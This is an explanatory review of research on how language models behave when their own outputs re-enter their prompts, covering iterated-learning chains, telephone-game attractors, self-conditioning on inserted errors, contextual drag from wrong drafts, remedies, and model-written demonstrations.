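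An ideal Bayesian learner in this loop ends up at its prior, meaning the beliefs it held before seeing any data. Let h be the coin's probability of heads, d the flips and p(h) the prior. The learner answers by sampling h from the posterior p(h | d), and the program then samples new flips from p(d | h). Suppose that the answers in some round already follow the prior. The flips drawn from them then have the distribution that the prior predicts, and averaging the posterior over such flips gives back the prior:

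Σ_d p(h | d) p(d) = p(h).

The next answers therefore follow the prior too. Under mild conditions, chains with any starting point approach this distribution.

The chain approaches the prior more slowly when each round includes more data. If the prior makes every h equally likely, the average answer after k heads in 10 flips is (k + 1)/12, so each round multiplies the distance between the average and 0.5 by 10/12. After 12 rounds, a chain that starts at 0.7 has an average of 0.52 with 10 flips per round and 0.66 with 100.

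Such a loop does very well on recursive stability, a limit on how much one original example can affect the output after many rounds. Changing one of the first 10 flips moves the first answer by 0.083 on average, but moves the answer 12 rounds later by only about 0.01. The effect shrinks because all the original evidence gradually loses its influence.

The same learner doesn't return to its prior if its outputs are added to the data and nothing is removed. The following table compares appending one label at a time with replacing all ten in every round. Each loop starts with 7 ones and 3 zeros.

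| How the model writes labels | Outputs added to the data | Outputs replace the data |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at the observed share | Average stays at 0.70; runs settle with a standard deviation of 0.14 | Average stays at 0.70; every run ends at 0 or 1 |
| Samples as a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior | Average stays at 0.67; runs settle with a standard deviation of 0.13 | Average moves to 0.50; estimates spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
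| Always writes the more common label | Share approaches 1 | Share is 1 after one round |

A loop therefore moves towards the prior only if the model has a prior and the loop loses its original data. Any change in the two top-row loops is random wandering, but replacement eventually removes all variety, while appending preserves some.

### Which priors the loop recovered

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task, with GPT-4's temperature set to 1 so that it would sample its answers. They chose tasks that psychologists had already used to study people's priors, and compared the results with published plots by eye.

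For everyday quantities such as lifespans, film running times and cake baking times, GPT-4's most common values matched those of people. The main difference was in the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate but GPT-4 did not. Zhu and Griffiths also ran chains on events whose dates are unknown. The median years were 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These dates describe GPT-4's answers under this procedure and are not evidence of when the events will happen.

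The lifespan task gives good evidence that GPT-4's predictions depend on background knowledge. The program gives GPT-4 a man's current age, asks how long he will live, and draws the next age at random between 1 and the prediction. A model that used only the likelihood would answer with the current age, because that age is most probable under the shortest lifespan that includes it. Its predictions would roughly halve each round, falling from a starting value of 150 to nearly 1 in 12 rounds. GPT-4's predictions settled at plausible lifespans instead.

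The evidence from judgments about cause and effect is weaker. Zhu and Griffiths recovered a prior for how strongly proteins switch genes on or off, then used it in a Bayesian model to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. For proteins that switch genes on, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers and a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.85 and 0.21 for a uniform prior. For proteins that switch genes off, the recovered prior had a higher correlation (0.79 against 0.72) but a slightly larger error (0.27 against 0.26). The two priors performed so similarly that these results are only modest evidence that the loop found what guides GPT-4's judgments.

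### A prior that may be an artefact

The coin-flip chains moved towards the extremes, and most of GPT-4's final estimates were near 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as a prior that resembles people's. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. If the model returns the observed share, for example predicting 70 heads in 100 flips after 7 in 10, the only randomness comes from the program's simulated flips. Chance then moves every chain to 0 or 1, as in the earlier loop that re-estimates a proportion without real data, even though the model has no prior favoring completely biased coins.

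After 12 rounds, the estimates from chains that start at 0.5 would have a standard deviation of 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5 that occurs when every chain is at 0 or 1.

Zhu and Griffiths estimate that the coin chains converged after a single round, but this seems inconsistent with their own plots, in which the distribution changes gradually. For the causal tasks, they judged convergence with a test that mainly detects shifts towards higher or lower values. If they used the same test for the coin chains, it could easily have missed a change, because the chains start evenly around 0.5 and spread out in both directions.

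Cui and Yu distinguish the two explanations by varying the starting point. A loop that samples from a posterior should end with the same distribution wherever it starts, while one that returns the observed share should end at 1 in 30% of chains that start at 0.3 and in 70% of those that start at 0.7. They find very different behaviour across models, all at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Final estimates for the coin |
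|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Depend on the start, as returning the observed share predicts |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Centred on 0.5 for every start |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly low for every start |
| GPT-4o | Near 1 for every start |

GPT-4o avoids predicting zero heads, so its chains can get stuck at 1 but not at 0, and they end near 1. A temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee varied answers, because if a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, sampling returns that number nearly every time.

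These results make random wandering a serious explanation for the original U shape, but they don't settle the question, because Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4. Comparing the final estimates from Zhu and Griffiths' chains, which started at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, would help test this explanation. On life expectancy, Cui and Yu find that all six of their models reach similar distributions from different starting points, which agrees with Zhu and Griffiths' account.

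A chain's estimates can become independent of its starting point even if the model doesn't sample from a posterior. This happens, for example, with a model that deterministically returns the posterior mean, (k + 1)/12. Its estimates settle into a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the uniform prior. The experiment would therefore show that a prior exists and where it is centred, but would make it look too narrow.

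Measurements by Chlon and colleagues suggest that the form of the question also matters. When Qwen2.5-7B reads a plain list of coin flips, its next-flip probabilities are closer to those of a Bayesian learner than to the observed share, by 0.13 bits after four flips but by almost nothing after 256. A model might therefore assign reasonable probabilities to the next flip and still repeat the observed share when asked for a number.

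### Passing text from one model to the next

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) adapt the game in which players whisper a message along a line and compare the last version with the original. They use six language models and 20 starting texts written by people. At each step, the model gets only the previous text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers run five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, starting text and instruction, and measure every text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

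To look for an attractor, a value that chains approach from different starts, they fit a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the 50-pass process would bring the value toward I/(1 − s). The researchers call this limit the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. With s = 0.5, half of an initial difference between two texts survives 50 passes. If every pass has the same effect, each removes 1.4% of the remaining difference, which would be very hard to see in a single output.

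The pull is weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing a text, and it is stronger for toxicity than for the other properties. Toxicity scores quickly converge to a narrow range near zero. Texts become shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Ranking models after a single pass can also be misleading. On the inspiration task, Mistral-7B's texts are less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one pass but more toxic after nine.

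Perez and colleagues find an attractor in every combination, but their definition is easy to meet. A strength of 1 means only that the final value doesn't depend on the initial one, and the final values could still be widely scattered. For the two Llama 3 models, positivity splits into two groups, which a single attractor can't describe. The narrow peak in toxicity is better evidence of convergence, because the values themselves become similar.

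The peak is not evidence that the models have a prior in Zhu and Griffiths' sense, because a model that removed a little rudeness on every pass would produce the same peak. The proof of convergence to a prior doesn't apply here either, since rephrasing a text doesn't involve inferring a hypothesis from data. Perez and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that the models have such a prior.

Other chains lose variety in their wording. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that text paraphrased over 15 rounds settles into a short cycle of a few phrasings, across different models, prompts and text lengths. Alternating between models or prompts disturbs the cycles only slightly.

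If a model always writes its most likely output and its texts have a maximum length, it must eventually repeat itself. There are only finitely many possible texts, so one must recur, and because each text fully determines the next, the chain then repeats everything that followed it. But this could take far more than 15 rounds, so the models must strongly favour a few phrasings to reach a cycle within 15.

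Sampling can keep a chain out of such a cycle, but not reliably. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) have models repeatedly rephrase sentences or translate them into another language and back. Some chains settle into a small recurring set of sentences, while others are still producing new ones when the experiment ends. Variety can rise or fall, depending on the temperature and the starting sentence. New wording doesn't necessarily preserve the original meaning. When Perez and colleagues raise Llama3-8B's temperature, the pull towards the attractors gets stronger in the rephrasing and inspiration tasks.

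How much meaning survives a chain depends on its languages, models and instructions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) finds that distortion in translation chains depends on the intermediate languages, particularly on how similar they are to the original language and how common they are in the training data. Adding more languages or models often increases distortion. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeats an earlier telephone game without its instruction to be accurate and finds that messages lose their original meaning significantly faster. This fits Perez and colleagues' finding that looser tasks have stronger attractors. A chain's apparent reliability may therefore come partly from the wording of its prompt.

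*Lost Before Translation* (2026) sends content through 100 passes between models that keep no memory of earlier rounds, then shows readers either the original or the final version. It concludes that readers may not notice what the text has lost and may even reward the changes.

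## Tests that place a model's errors in its prompt

A model working through a long task has its earlier answers in its prompt, and it often makes more errors late in the task than early on. The earlier errors may be causing the later ones, but the prompt is also much longer by then, and models tend to do worse on long prompts whatever they contain. Comparing runs with many early errors to runs with few doesn't settle the question, because harder questions throughout a run could cause both the early and late errors. Experimenters therefore keep the questions and the number of turns fixed, replace some of the model's past answers with wrong ones, and measure whether the next answer is correct.

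### A running sum with inserted errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its value, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Nearly all the models get the first turn right. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, has made an error in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not reach that error rate until turn 69.

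The accuracy of a turn depends only on whether the model correctly adds the new word's value to the previous total in its history, even if that total is wrong. For example, if the true total is 57 but the history gives it as 60, and the next word is worth 25, the correct answer for that turn is 85 rather than 82. An earlier mistake therefore doesn't automatically make every later turn wrong.

Sinha and colleagues then write artificial histories with a chosen error rate and measure accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy is lower than at the first turn because of the history's length. This effect shrinks as models get larger, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct) are nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history is correct. But as the share of wrong totals in the history rises, accuracy at turn 100 falls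 steadily in these three models as well as the smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same tendency as in-context learning. A history of wrong totals is also a list of demonstrations, and its most likely continuation may be another wrong total. This would explain why size doesn't help, since larger models are better at continuing a pattern. The larger models in the earlier flipped-label experiments also followed wrong labels more closely. Sinha and colleagues further claim that self-conditioning increases with size, but this is harder to judge because a model that starts near 100% accuracy has more accuracy to lose.

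The inserted errors are numbers placed where the tested model's answers would be, not mistakes it made, so the experiment shows the effect of reading wrong answers attributed to the model. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with edited histories. In its tests, a model keeps a counter that rises by 1 at each step, and an inserted block of text can make it lose count. The paper withdraws its earlier explanation that the block's content was responsible, because the block may have caused the failure just by disrupting the prompt's layout. Sinha and colleagues largely avoid this problem by keeping the format the same at every error rate.

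### Reasoning before each answer

When the Qwen3 models write out extended reasoning before each answer, however, their accuracy at turn 100 stays about the same at every error rate, even when every earlier answer is wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to answer correctly rather than continue the text in the most likely way. The second is that the researchers delete the reasoning from earlier turns, so only the model's past totals remain in the prompt and it starts each turn afresh.

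Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting does not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models stop reasoning if their earlier reasoning is missing from the history, so Sinha and colleagues generate histories that contain both reasoning and errors. Accuracy still falls as the error rate rises. This test changes both the type of model and the content of the history, so it can't show which of the two reasons is right.

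Sinha and colleagues read the Qwen3 models' reasoning and report that it doesn't refer back to earlier answers. But a model that ignores the last total has to add up all the values from the beginning. In the example above, it would answer 82, while the definition of a correct update requires 85. So either the models did use the last total, or the scoring in this test accepted the true sum. If the models recomputed the sum, they avoided the errors by not using their earlier answers, which may not be possible when the next step depends on earlier work.

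Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) resemble self-conditioning. For example, one shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This evidence is much weaker than that from the running-sum experiment, because nobody reran these tasks with the first mistake removed. An agent may repeat a mistake only because it lacks the same knowledge each time. The percentages also cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents recover.

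### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Contextual drag is a model's tendency to make errors similar to those in an incorrect draft in its prompt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure it in 11 reasoning models on eight tasks. Four are the 2024 and 2025 editions of the mathematics competitions AIME and HMMT. The others are GPQA Diamond; MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; CRUXEval-I, which asks for an input that makes a program produce a given output; and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle.

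The three best open-weight models on each task wrote the drafts. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which these models had given at least two correct and two incorrect answers. Each tested model then attempted every problem 16 times with no draft, with one incorrect draft and with two. Prompts with a draft included instructions to check it step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas. The table shows percentage accuracy in each condition.

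| Model | AIME 2024, 10 problems | AIME 2025, 13 problems | Game of 24, 653 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8, 98.8, 95.0 | 94.2, 90.4, 92.3 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88.8, 88.1, 86.3 | 87.5, 81.7, 82.7 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3, 43.8, 43.8 | 66.8, 55.3, 40.4 | 77.3, 56.9, 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9, 17.5, 21.3 | 51.9, 18.8, 20.7 | 78.3, 41.6, 39.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8, 67.5, 63.1 | 78.4, 61.5, 51.0 | 79.5, 56.7, 51.5 |
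| Qwen3-32B | 65.0, 41.3, 30.0 | 54.8, 31.3, 31.3 | 78.5, 43.4, 25.5 |

The drops in the open-weight models are too large and too consistent to be chance. The evidence for the proprietary models is much weaker. GPT-5's drop on AIME 2025 is 12 answers out of 208, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on AIME 2024 doesn't change with one draft. The published confidence intervals don't help because they appear to be several times too narrow, with a margin of only 1.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B on 160 answers to ten problems. Some scores may also contain a copying error, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro match to two decimal places in all three AIME 2025 conditions.

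Testing on problems that a model solves only some of the time also makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. On a problem that the model almost always solves, a wrong draft would be rare and probably easier to reject. But the less certain problems are where a user would most want a second attempt to help.

A wrong draft in the prompt can help a model. On HMMT 2024, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rises from 21.9% with no draft to 27.0% with two wrong ones, perhaps because the drafts came from stronger models and contained some correct steps.

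### Evidence that models reuse the draft's structure

A wrong draft could lower accuracy just by distracting the model, so Cheng and colleagues use the Game of 24 to test whether the new answers resemble the draft. Players must combine four numbers, using each once, to make 24. With 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, a wrong draft might be 6 × 8 / (4 + 2), which equals 8. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives 24, but so does 8 + 4 + 6 × 2, which has a quite different structure.

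Each expression forms a tree, with numbers at the ends of the branches and operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. The draft is at distance 1 from the first solution above, because only one sign changes, and is farther from the second.

Across the models, answers written after reading a draft are closer to it than answers written without one. The gap remains when Cheng and colleagues remove the instruction to reuse sound ideas, so the instruction can't be the whole cause. With two drafts in the prompt, answers are also closer to the nearer of the two.

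A small distance isn't necessarily an error, as the first solution shows. The measure establishes that the draft influences the structure of the next answer, but the evidence of harm comes from the accuracy figures. The measure also compares final expressions, so it gives only indirect evidence about the reasoning that led to them.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

If the model only failed to notice the draft's mistakes, a warning should fix the problem, so Cheng and colleagues repeat the test with several warnings in the prompt that the draft's answer is incorrect and must not be copied. They conclude that these warnings are not enough. Their results averaged over the eight tasks are more mixed than this conclusion suggests.

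| Model | Average fall with an unlabelled wrong draft | Average fall with the draft labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17 points | 19 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 21 |
| Nemotron-32B | 19 | 3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 10 |

Labelling the wrong draft as wrong removes most of the accuracy loss for the Nemotron models and Qwen3-32B, about a third for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the improvement comes from multiple-choice questions, where learning that one option is wrong makes the right one easier to guess. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B scores 80.5% with a labelled wrong draft and 70.6% with no draft. The label also helps on AIME 2025, which isn't multiple-choice, raising Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 31.3% to 46.9%, compared with 54.8% with no draft.

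Cheng and colleagues also look at runs in which the model correctly judged the draft to be wrong. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B solves only 28.5% of the problems in these runs, still far below its 51.9% without a draft. In the Game of 24 it scores 79.0%, slightly above its score without a draft, so most of the accuracy it loses on this task seems to come from runs in which it failed to reject the draft. Nemotron-32B scores 93.3% on AIME 2024 after rejecting the draft, compared with 83.8% without one. These comparisons favour the model, because the runs in which it judged the draft correctly may also be those in which it reasoned well.

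The instruction to check the draft can also lower accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues remove it, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy with one wrong draft rises from 17.5% to 41.3% on AIME 2024 and from 18.8% to 46.6% on AIME 2025. Most of this model's largest losses therefore depend on combining a wrong draft with an instruction to verify it. The paper states that explicit verification partly helps, which is true in some other cases. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, Nemotron-32B scores 49.4% with the instruction and 39.4% without it.

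Going from no draft to one draft adds text and instructions to the prompt as well as an error. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) finds that extra context can by itself shorten a model's reasoning and reduce its self-checks, and that asking the model to check everything again narrows the gap. This effect could account for some of the drag, but probably not most of it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) adds irrelevant text to prompts for several models, including GPT-OSS-120B, whose average accuracy changes by at most 0.6 points. But its tasks differ from those of Cheng and colleagues, who did not test an irrelevant draft of the same length, which is needed to settle the question.

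### Refining the same answer repeatedly

Some systems have a model revise its answer several times, with its latest attempt in the prompt. The first attempt may be right or wrong, so the outcome depends on both how much correct attempts help and how much wrong ones hurt. Cheng and colleagues find that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declines over such rounds. A majority vote among independent attempts steadily improves accuracy.

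Their other results allow a rough calculation of why. On the AIME 2024 problems, GPT-OSS-20B scores 73.1% when the draft is correct and 17.5% when it is wrong. If a share a of its drafts is correct, its accuracy in the next round should be

73.1a + 17.5(1 − a) per cent.

The first attempt is right 51.9% of the time, so the second should be right 46.4% of the time and the third 43.3%, with later attempts approaching 39.4%. Drafts would help on average only if more than 62% of them were correct. The same calculation on the other three competition sets also ends below the accuracy without a draft.

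This loop is stable in one sense, because each round multiplies any difference in starting accuracy by 0.56. Accuracy settles at a lower level because wrong drafts reduce it more than correct ones raise it. The calculation treats all problems alike and assumes that the model responds to its own drafts as it does to those of other models, so the exact figures are unreliable. It also covers only one model, which Cheng and colleagues chose because contextual drag affects it most. A model that gains a lot from correct drafts and loses little from wrong ones would improve in the same loop.

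### Errors within a single chain of reasoning

Errors in a model's own reasoning can also mislead it before it gives an answer. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines four reasoning models' failed attempts at mathematics problems. In 89% of the reasoning errors, the model made a wrong commitment early and failed to correct it. Restarting the reasoning at a suitable point improves accuracy.

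That figure comes only from attempts that failed, so it is of little use for estimating how often an error leads to failure. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) starts with questions that the model answered correctly. It changes one step of the reasoning, deletes everything after that step and has the model continue. The error leads to a wrong final answer in 27.8% of cases. In 26.9% the model corrects it, and in the remaining 45.3% the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. These rates depend on a second model's classification of the text. With a simpler, rule-based method, the share of wrong answers is 43.0%. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise finds that reasoning models often answer correctly after an inserted error.

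Both sets of results can be true. Most inserted errors may do no harm on questions a model can solve, while most failures on harder questions begin with an early mistake that the model never revisits.

### Why Qwen3 resists errors in one test and not the other

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models are unaffected by a hundred turns of wrong totals in the prompt, but they score more than 20 points lower when the prompt contains one wrong draft solution to a mathematics problem. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

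When the prompt contains only a wrong total, without the reasoning behind it, the model has no flawed method to copy. A draft is a full solution, so it can still contain a flawed method, even though Cheng and colleagues also delete the hidden reasoning that preceded it. The tree-edit results show models reusing a draft's structure, which suggests that this difference matters. Gemma 3's failure when its history includes flawed reasoning also suggests this, though Gemma 3 lacks Qwen3's training.

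In the running-sum task, the model also answers a new question each turn, and the dictionary supplies everything it needs, while the drafts address the same problem the model has to solve, and the prompt encourages it to reuse them. The model can recompute a sum with near certainty, but on the competition problems Qwen3-32B succeeds only 50 to 65% of the time in most sets. A plausible wrong solution may therefore often look better than what the model would produce alone.

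The errors also appear in different places: the wrong totals are in the model's own past turns, while the draft is in the user's message. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) shows that a short instruction to try a different approach redirects a model when it comes as a new user message, but not when the same words appear in the middle of the model's reasoning. A draft in the user's message may therefore influence the model more than a number in an old answer.

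Authorship of the drafts is a less likely explanation. GPT-OSS-20B wrote none of them and has some of the largest losses, so a model can be misled by drafts it didn't write. Qwen3-32B was one of the three models that wrote the drafts for AIME 2024 but not for AIME 2025, and with one draft it lost almost the same amount on both, 23.8 points in 2024 and 23.6 in 2025. This is a weak test, because the problems differ and Qwen3-32B wrote only some of the 2024 drafts.

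A model's own mistakes could still be harder for it to correct than someone else's. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) train models to spot and fix artificial errors in chains of reasoning. The training doesn't significantly improve their performance, partly because artificial errors differ from those that models make themselves. Even when a model detects its own error, it often repeats it. The totals inserted in the running-sum test are also artificial, so real errors might have a stronger effect.

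To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give one Qwen3 model the same set of problems and vary one feature of the history at a time:

| Change to the history | Result if this feature explains the conflict |
|---|---|
| Keep only the draft's final answer | Most of the loss on competition problems disappears |
| Add flawed working to every past turn of the running sum | Accuracy at turn 100 starts to fall with the error rate |
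| Replace the draft with a wrong solution to a different problem | Most of the loss disappears |
| Move the draft from the user's message to an earlier turn of the model's | The loss shrinks |
| Replace the model's own wrong draft with another model's draft that has the same wrong answer | The loss shrinks |

Each condition would need two matching control prompts, one with a correct draft and one with irrelevant text of the same length. The instructions would have to stay the same throughout, because GPT-OSS-20B's results change so much when it is told to verify. The Game of 24 would suit most of these comparisons better than AIME, because Cheng and colleagues have 653 suitable puzzles and a program can check every answer. The first comparison would need competition problems instead, and many more than ten, because a final answer in the Game of 24 already shows the whole structure of a solution.

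### Removing past answers

The simplest remedy is to hide the errors from the model. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns, and it stays accurate for longer when this window is smaller. The running sum suits this method unusually well, because the last total is all the model needs from earlier turns. A smaller window also shortens the prompt, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing errors.

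In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) removes the model's replies from the conversation and keeps everything the user has said. The test uses 48 mathematics word problems, each revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns.

| Model | Final success with its own replies in the prompt | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |
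| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout is not statistically significant. After several turns of replying that it needs more information, Mistral-7B often mistakenly gives that reply again when it has all the information it needs. This is close to self-conditioning, except that the earlier replies were appropriate when the model wrote them. The pattern of replies misleads the model, so a history can cause errors even if it contains none.

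Şenol also runs dialogues of 100 turns in which the model tracks quantities such as stock in a warehouse. With the full history, accuracy falls from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns, even though the questions don't get harder. If a program replaces the history with a correct summary of the current quantities, accuracy is 0.52 to 0.59 higher. This does more than remove the history, because it also gives the model the quantities it would otherwise have to track. A real system would have to produce that summary without access to the right answers.

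Two other studies support removing past replies but suggest doing so selectively. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that deleting the model's earlier replies recovers part of the accuracy lost in multi-turn mathematics, and that shorter histories often work about as well as full ones in real conversations. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) finds that editing past replies, while controlling for length, changes later results. The effect depends on the task, the model and which reply is edited, so deleting every past reply would also remove useful ones.

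### Checking and rewriting past answers

Asking a model to check its past answers is less reliable than removing them. When Sinha and colleagues tell models to verify the previous total at every turn, Gemma 3 models do better at first, but the checks use up the room in the prompt sooner, and accuracy then drops more sharply. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on hardly improve, partly because they make new arithmetic mistakes while checking. A single correction from outside the model may not be enough either. In the counter task of *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a statement correcting the count after the first error often has less influence than the wrong numbers already in the history.

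Cheng and colleagues test two ways to clean up a wrong draft before the model uses it. In one, the model revises the draft and then solves the problem with the revised version in the prompt. In the other, it first writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, then keeps only the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the strategy. Here is the average accuracy of six open-weight models:

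| Task | No draft | Wrong draft, no instruction to check | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 59.2% | 48.6% | 59.3% | 57.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 54.8% | 28.9% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| CRUXEval-I | 69.1% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |

Filtering works better than revision on GPQA Diamond, perhaps because the strategy comes from a fresh look at the question. Both methods at least double the computation, yet on average neither clearly beats having no draft. If a draft is already known to be wrong, discarding it takes less computation and is usually at least as accurate. Exceptions include Nemotron-32B, which scores 92.0% on HMMT 2025 with a filtered draft and 80.4% with none.

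### Training a model to start again

Throwing away every draft would also lose the correct ones. Cheng and colleagues try to teach GPT-OSS-20B to tell correct drafts from incorrect ones, using 40,000 of each. In the training examples with a correct draft, the model checks it and reuses the answer. In those with an incorrect draft, the model rejects it and then solves the problem without referring to it. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this fine-tuning. The last column gives the expected accuracy if half the drafts were correct.

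| Problems | Wrong draft | Correct draft | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5, then 40.6 | 73.1, then 50.6 | 45.3, then 45.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8, then 20.7 | 73.6, then 49.0 | 46.2, then 34.9 |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3, then 19.2 | 70.3, then 44.9 | 41.8, then 32.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2, then 27.8 | 76.8, then 49.1 | 49.0, then 38.5 |

The fine-tuned model does better with wrong drafts, but its accuracy with correct drafts falls by 22 to 28 points, to about the original model's accuracy without a draft. When half the drafts are correct and half are wrong, it does worse than the original model on three of the four sets. The training seems to have made the model use all drafts less, and a constant predictor makes an extreme version of the same trade-off. Reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer raises accuracy with wrong drafts by less, 1.9 to 5.0 points.

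### Later models and errors with lasting effects

The models in both main experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In its tasks, an agent uses tools to fill in a plan, such as a weekly meal schedule. The researchers stop another model's work at 319 points where it has saved a wrong value, edit the record of its actions and let one of the two newer models continue. They then measure the share of the next few entries that end up correct. In most cases, these entries include the one with the wrong value.

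Adding a truthful note that identifies the mistake and gives the right value raises this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the record so that the agent appears to have saved the right value instead lowers the share from 50% to 44%. Both changes put the right value in the prompt, but the rewritten record implies that nothing is left to fix, even though the wrong value is still in the plan.

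Deleting errors from the prompt is therefore safe only if they have no effects outside it. A wrong total in a conversation has no such effects, but deleting the record of a wrong booking does not cancel the booking. Pakhomov and colleagues did not repeat either earlier experiment. They did not compare a history containing errors with an error-free history of the same length, and the agent's mistakes came from other models. Their results show that the newer models can make good use of an accurate report of an error. They did not test whether these models also make more mistakes after reading their own.

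## Model-written examples in practical prompting and agent systems

Developers put model-written examples into prompts despite these risks because good demonstrations are scarce. For a reasoning task, someone has to supply a question, a worked solution and an answer for every demonstration. Human-written demonstrations also vary in quality. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that accuracy on a symbolic reasoning task differed by up to 28.2% depending on who wrote the demonstrations. A model can write enough examples to fill even a very long prompt, and long prompts often help.

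Most systems go through some version of the same steps, and errors can enter at each of them.

| Step | How an error can enter | A way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Generate an example | The model writes a wrong answer, or a text that doesn't fit its label | Generate several versions |
| Check it | A weak checker accepts a wrong example, or a right answer hides faulty reasoning | Compare it with a known answer, run the code, or see whether the task succeeded |
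| Select what to keep | Several examples share one mistake | Choose varied examples |
| Store it | A rewrite drops details or turns a single case into a false rule | Keep the original record and delete entries that fail in use |
| Reuse it | A search finds examples with the same mistake the model would make on the query | Check the new answer before storing it |

If a system doesn't add its new answers to the store of examples, an error in one example can affect only the queries whose prompts contain it. The early methods below work this way. Agents that save their own runs reuse them as examples, so one bad entry can lead to others.

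### Early methods

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Generated In-Context Learning*, had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write whole demonstrations. The model reads the query and a label, then writes a new text to fit that label. If the query is a favourable film review, the model writes other reviews, including negative ones. Eight such examples go into the prompt unchecked.

Prompting with these generated examples beats using no demonstrations on all four classification tasks tested. On the two sentiment tasks, eight generated examples also beat up to five human-labelled ones, and Kim and colleagues estimate that a generated example is worth about 0.6 of a human-labelled one. Accuracy also varies less between runs than with randomly chosen human-labelled examples, but this doesn't necessarily make individual predictions more stable. Each query gets its own generated examples,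 so the effects of good and bad examples average out over the test set, whereas one poor set of human-labelled examples can lower accuracy on every query that shares it.

Zhang and colleagues use real questions and have a version of GPT-3 write only the solutions. Without demonstrations, the model solves 78.7% of the 600 arithmetic problems in the MultiArith dataset. Accuracy is 82.8% when the demonstrations use the questions most similar to the query, 86.2% when they use random questions, and 91.7% with demonstrations written by people.

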